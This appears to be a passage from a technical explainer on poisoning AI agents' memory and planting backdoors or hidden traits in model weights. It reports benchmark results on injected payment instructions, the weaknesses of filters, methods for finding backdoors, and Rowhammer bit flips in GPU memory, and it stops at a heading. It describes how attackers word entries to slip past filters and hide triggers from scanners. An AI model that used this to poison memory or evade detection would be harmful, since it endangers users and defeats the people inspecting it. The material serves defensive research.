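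HERMES saves more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Multiplying the rate in each row by the share of written entries that influenced a later session, then averaging the rows, gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Saving freely and loading memory every session help HERMES remember, but they also make it easier to poison. The benchmark gave the agents some of the content directly instead of having them fetch it, so the rates in real use may differ.

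MemoryDojo holds the agent fixed and changes the memory system. In the simplest setting, an agent works through 3 to 35 tasks in one area, such as banking or travel. A tool result in the first task contains a false instruction, for example to send a small payment to a certain account. The researchers tested a plain version, then had a language model improve the wording for each memory system over several rounds. These are the results with GPT-5.6-Luna:

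| Memory system | Stored the plain version | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | Same, with improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time, so those four differ in what happens after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, which did not include the instruction. Someone reading the store would have found the malicious instruction, though it did not reach the agent. In a Memora run, the search returned a harmless fact linked to the poisoned session, and the link brought the instruction into the agent's context, so an inspector who looked only at the fact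 would have approved it.

Yang and colleagues also traced copies of the instruction. In 18% to 40% of the cases where a later task retrieved the plain version, the retrieved text included an entry that had picked up the instruction after the first session. With improved wording, this rose to between 37% and 63%. The benchmark doesn't write retrieved text directly back into memory, so the new copies came from what the agent later did and said, and deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

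When the agents started with about 48 old conversations in memory and worked across several areas, the effect shrank again. Letta retrieved the instruction in 8% of later tasks, down from 56% without the old conversations, and never carried it out. With Memora, the agent carried it out in only 5% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs. The 45% figure is more relevant for an instruction that sends money.

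### How a filter judges an entry

Most defences act when the agent writes to memory. A filter scores each candidate entry for risk and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues tested the main kinds of defence on ten models and published the formulas for several of these defences, so readers can see what each one can and cannot catch.

The simplest filters check an entry's wording. They search for phrases typical of injected commands, or use a small model trained to recognise them, such as Meta's Prompt Guard. A novelty filter searches for words, addresses and web domains not already in memory. Another option is to ask a second language model whether the entry is safe to store. In this benchmark, a small model, Qwen3-8B, did this check. It received the entry, a label for its source, and a shortened summary of the memory.

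A consistency check compares the new entry with entries that the system already trusts. In MemPoison its score is

r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

where a measures how many words the entry shares with a trusted one, s measures whether details such as email addresses conflict, and u registers language such as "replace" or "switch". The filter rejects anything above 0.58. Suppose the memory holds a supplier's payment address and a new entry changes it. With a at 0.6 and the other two at 1, the score is 0.82, and the filter rejects the entry whether the change is fraudulent or genuine. Now suppose the memory contains nothing about the supplier. Then a is 0 and the score cannot exceed 0.55, so a false claim about a new supplier always gets in. The method also assumes that the trusted entries are correct. If the false line is already among them, the filter will protect it against the correction.

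The benchmark has three types of attack. A direct attack is a single, openly false record. A joint attack uses several records that do harm only in combination. A dormant record takes effect only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. The table gives the share of later answers that matched the attacker's target, averaged over the ten models.

| Filter | Direct | Joint | Dormant |
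|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Novelty | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard (wording) | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Removal of command-like wording, then a risk score | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Second model | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Consistency with trusted entries | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Novelty, consistency and source weighting combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The novelty filter barely affected direct attacks, probably because a false statement about a familiar subject can use mostly familiar words. The researchers also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It hardly reduced the attacks, because well-written false statements don't have unusually high perplexity. It also cut the agents' accuracy on clean tasks from 94% to 61%, because hostnames and pieces of code have high perplexity even when they are genuine.

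All the other filters left accuracy on clean tasks at about 93% or 94%, but this test doesn't measure their main drawback, which is the loss of honest notes. In the clean runs the memory held only background records, which the novelty and consistency filters let in without checking. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of clean entries in a separate sample, which means accepting the loss of about 15% of honest notes. They also tried rejecting every new entry. This blocked every attack, but the agents then answered only 2.2% of questions correctly when the answer depended on a genuine update. Sunil and colleagues also had trouble setting the threshold in their own filters, which blocked everything if it was too strict and missed subtle attacks if it was too loose.

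The attacks in MemPoison were also fixed in advance, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an adaptive attack against a different defence, a set of system prompt warnings that a program had optimised against attacks. On Kimi-K2.6, the warnings reduced successful writes from 95% to 6%. When the researchers repeated their search for attack wording with the warnings in place, the rate rose to 65%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at zero.

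### Entries that pass when read one at a time

A plausible falsehood contains no suspicious wording. Dash and colleagues measured how this affects four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained command-like language but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts, records or procedures. Retraining another detector on memory poisoning made its detection rates for the two types nearly equal, but both were slightly below half. More training data may not help much, because the wording of an entry does not show whether it is true.

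The fake records of past successes in MPBench are of this type. They follow the agent's own format for recording experience, so the agent takes them for its own work and repeats the procedure. A related attack, called FARMA, forges records of the agent's past reasoning. The remedy has to come from outside the text. For example, the system could require proof before accepting that a step was completed, as Rahman and Kim propose for safety steps.

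In a joint attack, each record may be harmless by itself. For example, one entry records that a supplier has two bank accounts, another that payments to the newer account clear faster, and a third gives the newer account's number. An honest agent might store any of these. The agent will send money to the wrong place only if it retrieves them together. Checking every combination in advance is unrealistic, since 100,000 entries form about 5 billion pairs and 167 trillion groups of three.

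To find out whether such records really work together, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved text and ran the task again. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the drop in the attack's effect after removing one record or the other, and Δ₁₂ the drop after removing both. They computed

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it and reduces the effect as much as removing both, so Ω is positive. If either record is enough, removing only one changes nothing, and Ω is negative. Ω averaged 0.18, compared with a drop of 0.48 in the effect when both records were removed, so the attacks tended to need all their parts.

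A joint attack fails if any of its necessary records is missing, which makes it easier to stop than its reputation suggests. If a filter independently catches each of three necessary records half the time, all three get through only one time in eight. Gao and colleagues ranked retrieved entries by how much the system trusts their source, without rejecting any. This reduced the success rate of joint attacks from 52% to 17%, but did almost nothing against direct and dormant attacks. The need for every record helps explain the difference, because the system retrieves only three entries and moving one part of the attack down the list is often enough to exclude it. The protection disappears if the system retrieves more entries at a time. When the researchers raised that number with no defence in place, the success rate of joint attacks rose steeply.

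With no filter, dormant entries were the most successful type. Gao and colleagues describe them as a structural blind spot for any check at the write step, because the harm appears only later. Their results support this only in part. Compared with no filter, the consistency check reduced direct attacks by 89% and dormant ones by 64%, but the second model reduced both by about 75%. Many dormant entries state their condition openly, such as an instruction to send a copy of each month-end report to a certain address. A reader who knows the firm's addresses can object to that in advance. A behavioural test, however, in which someone gives the agent ordinary tasks and watches for trouble, misses a dormant entry because nothing happens until the right task comes up.

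### Ten false entries among 100,000

Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms, because poisoned entries are rare. For example, if 10 of a memory's 100,000 entries are poisoned, a filter that detects 95% of poisoned entries and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would flag, on average, about 2,000 clean entries and about 10 poisoned ones.

- Of the 10 poisoned entries, it flags 9.5 on average, so usually 9 or 10.
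- Of the 99,990 clean entries, it flags about 2,000.

A flagged entry is therefore poisoned about once in 211 cases. In general, if b is the share of poisoned entries, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

P(poisoned, if flagged) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to be about 0.0095%, or fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 clean entries. Raising the detection rate would barely help, because a filter that caught all 10 poisoned entries would still raise about 2,000 false alarms.

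The assumed false positive rate of 2% is plausible. In MPBench, PromptArmor had a false positive rate of 1% and caught 68% of attacks overall. If it did equally well on this memory, it would find about 7 of the 10 false entries and raise 1,000 false alarms. The thresholds in MemPoison are meant to keep 85% of clean entries, so they would produce about 15,000 false alarms. Attacks make up a far larger share of both benchmarks than of a normal memory, so a filter can be precise on the benchmarks even if nearly all its alarms in actual use would be false.

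If the system deletes every entry the filter flags, it loses 2,000 legitimate notes to remove 9 or 10 poisoned ones. There is also a 40% chance that at least one poisoned entry remains, assuming the filter catches each one independently. The deleted notes may include those that contradict the remaining poisoned entry, such as a genuine correction of the supplier's status.

The same filter is much more useful if it only flags entries for a reviewer to read first. Reading all 100,000 entries at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours. Reading the 2,000 or so flagged entries takes about 33 hours and finds 9.5 poisoned ones on average. The reviewer can also check entries in ways the filter cannot, such as by phoning the purchasing office, and a false alarm now wastes a minute of review instead of removing a clean entry. This works only if the reviewer stays attentive through some 200 clean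 entries for each poisoned one. An agent that reviews its own memory may not tire, but it judges each entry partly by other entries in the same store, which may also be poisoned.

A filter that ranks entries doesn't need a threshold. A standard measure of how well it ranks is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of models as they read documents, and reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. That is a strong result, but it requires access to the model's internals and concerns incoming documents, not stored entries. In a memory with 99,990 clean entries, an AUROC of 0.95 still means that about 5,000 of them rank above a poisoned one on average. At 0.99 the number is about 1,000. These averages can hide a lot of variation, since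 a ranking may place most of the poisoned entries near the top and one near the very bottom, and a careful attacker will try to write entries that rank near the bottom.

The review could also move to the read step. If the purchasing agent handles 50 orders a day and retrieves three entries for each, the filter has 150 entries to check, and a false positive rate of 2% produces about three false alarms a day. The filter can check the three entries for an order together, which exposes a joint attack, and it can see the request that would activate a dormant attack. Poisoned entries are probably also more common among retrieved entries than in the whole memory, because attackers word them to match likely requests, so an alarm is more likely to be correct. Reviewing at this step delays some orders and requires a person who can make about three phone calls a day to check the alarms.

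## Backdoors and hidden traits in a model's weights

If an agent favours a supplier because of its training, its notes contain no entry to check. An inspector has to detect the preference in the model's behaviour or find signs of it among the model's billions of weights.

### How training data writes a conditional rule

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more likely. Over a text x, the algorithm reduces

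L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This quantity measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a false document counts as much as a true one.

Suppose an attacker slips examples into the training data of a model that assesses purchasing bids. Every bid in the attacker's examples contains the same odd product code and gets a glowing assessment. In the rest of the data, assessments match the quality of the bids. The model can't predict both sets of examples well by ignoring the code or by praising every bid, so training pushes its weights towards a rule that nobody wrote down, which is to praise bids that contain the code and judge the rest on their merits.

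Two inequalities define the result:

P(misbehaviour, if the trigger is present) ≥ α

P(misbehaviour, if the trigger is absent) ≤ λ

Here α is high and λ is low. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) measures the same two rates under the names "attack success rate" and "false trigger rate". An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0.

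Ordinary testing mostly measures λ. If a share q of the test prompts contains the trigger, the tester sees misbehaviour at the rate

qα + (1 − q)λ

With α at 95%, λ at 0.1% and the trigger in one prompt per million, this comes to 0.1001%. A clean model that errs 0.1% of the time looks the same, and a larger test only measures the same rate more precisely. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is an arbitrary string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

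*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). A company could thoroughly test a model with the second kind of backdoor, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own needs.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

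Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models train on so much text that even a small percentage would be more than an attacker could realistically plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

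The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused when given a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester who came close to it would have seen nothing wrong.

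These experiments show how easy it is to plant a backdoor, but they give less evidence about how long it lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and teaching a model a subtle preference for one supplier might take more examples.

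An operator who still has the training data could search it for suspicious documents, but *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) shows a way around this search. The researchers made small models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training text, so a search for the secret would have found nothing. They first calculated how training on the secret would change the weights, then constructed other texts that would change them in nearly the same direction. Fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens had to come from these texts. The method was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained on it, so the test checked only whether the secret response was among the model's most probable next tokens, not whether the model would produce it. The method also assumes that the owner knows the model's architecture and tokenizer.

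### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also enter the weights through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Unlike the subliminal prompting that biased Weckbecker's network of agents, it leaves the trait in the weights after the context is gone.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and asked it for its favourite animal. In many cases, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

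The effect appears chiefly when teacher and student start from the same base model, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ in those weights. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights by

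s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whether the input is a question about cats or a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs no longer reduces to JΔ, and the argument fails.

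The theorem gives the direction of one small step but not its size, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will be after real training. It also assumes that training gave the teacher its trait. Nief and colleagues instead gave the teacher its trait with an instruction and never changed its weights, so the theorem suggests why their result is possible but does not strictly cover it.

Removing everything except numbers did not stop the trait from spreading, so filtering by meaning is not enough. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait spreads through the few tokens where the biased teacher and the unbiased model make different predictions, and that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect. Finding them requires running both models on the data, which someone with only a file of numbers from an unknown source cannot do.

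Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at higher and lower ranks. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI models, using a service that does not disclose how it fine-tunes, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

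The trait also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the students were trained on numbers under a prompt that called them ChatGPT. When the researchers asked about animals under the same prompt, 97.9% of replies mentioned wolves, the teacher's animal. Under Qwen's usual prompt the figure was 0.9%, and with no system prompt it was 13%. The model's normal rate was about 9%. By the definition above, these students had a high α and a low λ, with the system prompt as the trigger, though nobody had planted it deliberately. Someone who tested the model under a prompt other than the training one would probably have missed the trait.

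### Ways to search from outside

Apart from asking the model to name its own trigger, an inspector has four main methods, which differ in what they require in advance.

Trigger reconstruction uses optimisation to search for a backdoor's trigger. The inspector chooses an output that would reveal a backdoor, such as agreement to a harmful request. A program attaches a random string to a set of prompts and calculates which token changes would make that output more likely. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best, and repeats this up to several hundred times. The inspector then tests the string on new prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that such searches can work on models that sort inputs into a few classes, but scale badly to the large vocabularies of language models. The program also accepts any string that produces the output, including one that would make a clean model misbehave.

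If the trigger is a concept, such as the year being 2028, the inspector can search the activations instead of the text. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, assume that the inspector knows what the backdoor makes the model do. They look for numbers that produce this action when added to the activations, then compare these numbers with internal patterns they can interpret. The method identified triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

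A classifier trained on a model's activations works while the model is in use. The inspector runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, records the activations, and trains the classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier then scores every new input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for such classifiers on deliberately backdoored models, even when the contrasting texts did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. Both points can be right, because an inspector may be able to train the classifier without the trigger, but the classifier can detect the backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for checking one before purchase.

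An attacker who knows the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it. Even if the attacker doesn't do this, a classifier that looks for harmful requests may miss one that contains the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request.

An inspector with a trusted clean version of the model can run the same texts through both versions and look for unusual differences. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) did this with a model of only 33 million parameters. In the backdoored version, the trigger tokens produced much stronger interactions between internal features than most other tokens did, even though the analysis tool's training text did not contain the trigger. But the inspected text did contain the trigger, which a real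 inspector would have to find first. Someone who downloads a model may also have no clean version to compare it with, and legitimate fine-tuning can also cause differences between versions.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses the model itself as a source of possible triggers. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

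1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. The replies often contain fragments of training data.
2. It groups similar replies and extracts the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It scores each string x by how it affects the model on a few ordinary prompts, then keeps the ten strings with the lowest scores.
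4. It adds these ten strings to other prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over prompts of

w₁A + w₂H + w₃D

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to x, or how much x influences the way the model processes them. H is the randomness of the output, and D is how likely the model still is to give its original answer. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a narrow range of unusual replies.

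The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. In one of the five, it found a string that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the planted trigger.

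Approximate triggers are useful because backdoors often respond to them. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, this tolerance varies between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

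Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and should be only one part of a wider defence. The researchers' claim that it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour is true only of the first three steps. The fourth used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. An inspector would need a third test to detect a model's preference for one supplier, and would first have to think of that possibility.

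The scanner also depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The texts came from a single setting instead of 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves fewer recurring strings to find.

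| Method | What the inspector needs in advance | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and a description of the bad behaviour | A string that causes the behaviour, whether or not anyone planted it |
| Activation classifier | Contrasting example texts and access to activations during use | The moment when a trigger takes effect |
| Comparison with a clean model | A trusted version of the same model, and texts that come near the trigger | Texts that the two versions process differently |
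| Microsoft's scanner | The weights and a test for the kind of misbehaviour | Likely triggers, mainly fixed strings |

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing search methods, made from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender in this setup has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model, doesn't know the trigger, and can't be sure that a backdoor exists.

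The backdoors are meant to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or disparage one named person. Some triggers are a short word or phrase. Others are a style of slang or any of several names for one politician. In the attack on a named person, a conversation about that person triggers the backdoor.

The table gives measured values of α and λ, the rates of misbehaviour with and without the trigger, for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

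| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | 38% / 11% | 22% / 13% | 64% / 1% | 82% / 23% | 79% / 45% | 40% / 0% |
| Label harmful as safe | 100% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 15% / 1% | 70% / 0% | 96% / 8% |
| Negative tone | 83% / 2% | 85% / 1% | 5% / 2% | 71% / 1% | 75% / 3% | 8% / 1% |
| Disparage one person | 95% / 0% | 63% / 0% | 92% / 3% | 97% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

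Some of these are poor backdoors. The 12-billion-parameter model answers 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, so it would fail an ordinary safety test. The attack on a named person best fits the definition of a backdoor, and a search that inserts random tokens into neutral prompts would not reveal it.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search, the kind of trigger reconstruction described above. It never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests.

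A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The method generally did well where the backdoor had a strong effect.

However, the researchers added the planted trigger to the candidate pool. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a defender would have tried it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time.

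For a trigger of one token, the defender could solve this by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million runs of the model. For a trigger of two tokens, testing all of the roughly 16 billion candidates would take about 2.5 trillion runs. Longer phrases are impractical to test without another source of candidates, such as the memorised fragments that Microsoft's scanner collects. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger, which a real defender would not know. This may matter less if position has as little effect as the work on neuron pruning suggests.

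Even when the pool contains the trigger, a defender who sees only the ranking has to decide whether the top entry was planted. In the 8-billion-parameter model with the refusal backdoor, a typical random token got the model to comply 53% of the time. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe. In another case, the planted trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of strings that nobody had planted. Hughes and colleagues observe that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is a reason not to deploy it, but it isn't proof of an attack, because careless training might have the same effect.

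To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how a candidate changes the link between the input and the weights. Let B be a number that indicates how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal. The researchers calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on B. If σ is the largest factor by which M can magnify such a change, the ratio

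ρ = σ(prompt with candidate) / σ(prompt alone)

falls when the candidate bypasses the model's normal mechanism for refusing. Nearly all planted triggers had a ratio below 0.80, while most of the jailbreak-like tokens were above it. This is a promising second check on a shortlist. The cutoff still needs testing on new models, since the paper sets it at 0.70 in the method and 0.80 in the results.

Backdoors with semantic triggers also respond to phrases that weren't used in training. One trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, at rates of up to 97%. A defender might therefore find such a backdoor by trying broad categories of words, without knowing the exact name. Hughes and colleagues still worry less about their own triggers than about ones that depend on the model recognising its situation, which a few words may not capture.

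The researchers also tried to make backdoors harder to detect by comparing the model with a clean one. During training, they penalised any change in how the model processed inputs without the trigger. The general abilities of the 8-billion-parameter models collapsed. In the other models, the backdoors for negative tone still activated about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. The refusal backdoors mostly failed. The reported results show only whether the backdoors worked, not whether a comparison would miss them.

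### Why no single weight states the rule

A weight's meaning depends on the inputs that reach it. Suppose an artificial neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when the total exceeds 1.5, so it fires only if both inputs are 1. The same weights and threshold could detect "brake parts from a new supplier" or "a bid with the odd product code", depending on what the inputs represent. In a language model, each neuron may receive thousands of inputs, and it takes part in many behaviours.

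The parts of a backdoor can also be in different places in the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Separate features passed the signal on and tracked the new language. An inspector who disabled only the features that identify the trigger might leave the backdoor working.

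Backdoors also have no standard location in a model's weights. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing up to 90% of the network sometimes made negative-tone backdoors stronger, even as the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. A few backdoors may be impossible to find by any feasible inspection because an attacker has hidden them with cryptography.

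Some hidden traits do have a compact description. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA addition, a pattern spread across the whole matrix, was usually enough to reproduce most of the student models' preference for an animal. They could isolate this direction because they had the addition separately from the original weights. Someone who receives a finished model usually gets only the sum of the two, and without the original weights to subtract, they can't find out what the last round of training added.

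## Error correction, checksums and records of origin

An inspector with a trustworthy record of a model's original weights doesn't need to understand the weights to tell whether somebody has changed them. Comparison with an earlier record works for any data, including an agent's notes, and engineers have long used it to detect faults in computer memory.

### Repairing single bits

A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip. To repair such errors, the hardware stores extra bits that it uses to find the flipped bit. The Hamming (7,4) code, one of the simplest error-correcting codes, stores four bits of data in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits. The hardware sets each parity bit so that the group of positions it checks, including its own, contains an even number of 1s.

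| Check | Positions in the group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each position belongs to the checks whose numbers add up to it, so position 6 belongs to checks 2 and 4. The data 1011 becomes 0110011. If position 6 flips, the memory holds 0110001. The positions in check 1 still contain an even number of 1s, but those in check 2 and those in check 4 each contain an odd number. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the hardware flips position 6 back.

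If position 3 flips as well, checks 1 and 4 fail, which points to position 5. The hardware then flips the correct bit there, and the word now has three errors. Memory with error correction (ECC) therefore usually has one more parity bit covering the whole word. After two flips, the total number of 1s is still even but other checks fail, so the hardware can report the error but not repair it. After three flips, the total is odd, just as it is after one, and the hardware may again flip a correct bit.

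Single errors can build up in words that no program reads. Scrubbing prevents this by reading every word at intervals and correcting any single flip before another one hits the same word. Suppose flips occur independently at an average rate of λ per word. Over an interval T, the probability that a word suffers at least two is

1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT) ≈ (λT)²/2

when λT is small. Dividing by T gives λ²T/2 uncorrectable errors per word per unit of time, so halving the interval halves the rate. For example, take a memory of a billion words in which one word in a million suffers a flip each day. With a daily sweep, an uncorrectable error occurs about once every 2,000 days. With a weekly sweep, it occurs about once every 286 days.

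This calculation assumes that flips are independent. If an attacker can cause two flips in the same word within a second, sweeping more often won't help. Scrubbing also depends on redundancy, which ordinary notes lack. An agent could reread its notes every night, but it couldn't reconstruct a corrupted line about the approved supplier from that line alone. It would need a second record, such as the purchasing office's list.

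### Bit flips in model weights

Rowhammer is an attack that accesses rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that it works on the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. They assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same NVIDIA A6000 GPU as the victim and that error correction was off. They found only eight bits they could flip, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

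The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits. For a typical small weight, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Five image-recognition models had accuracies between 57% and 80%, and such a flip cut them to 0.12% or less. This was the worst result of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of a model's accuracy. Flipping bits in the digits had almost no effect.

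Error correction stops this attack. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, but a stronger attack, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), has since got past it. The new attack flipped up to 23,500 times as many bits per gigabyte as the 2025 attack, which made two or three flips in the same word much more likely. With error correction on, it caused about one double flip per hour on an A6000. The hardware detected these and shut down the GPU, but only after about 10 milliseconds, during which a program could still use the corrupted data. Triple flips were much rarer, but the hardware could miscorrect them without raising an alarm.

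The researchers used these errors to give their own program privileges it should not have had. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already done this by corrupting page tables, which determine which parts of memory a program may access. An attacker with such control may no longer need luck to hit a useful weight. All of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's GPU. The 2025 study found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory.

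Integrity checks suit this kind of corruption because a model's weights should not change while it is in use. Any difference from the original is therefore an error or a deliberate edit, even if it is too small to affect the model's accuracy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Behavioural tests could easily miss such a backdoor, but a comparison with the original weights would detect it as reliably as a change to every weight. The comparison must cover the running copy, because Rowhammer changes the weights in the GPU's memory and a check of the file on disk would find nothing wrong.

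### Hashes and hash trees

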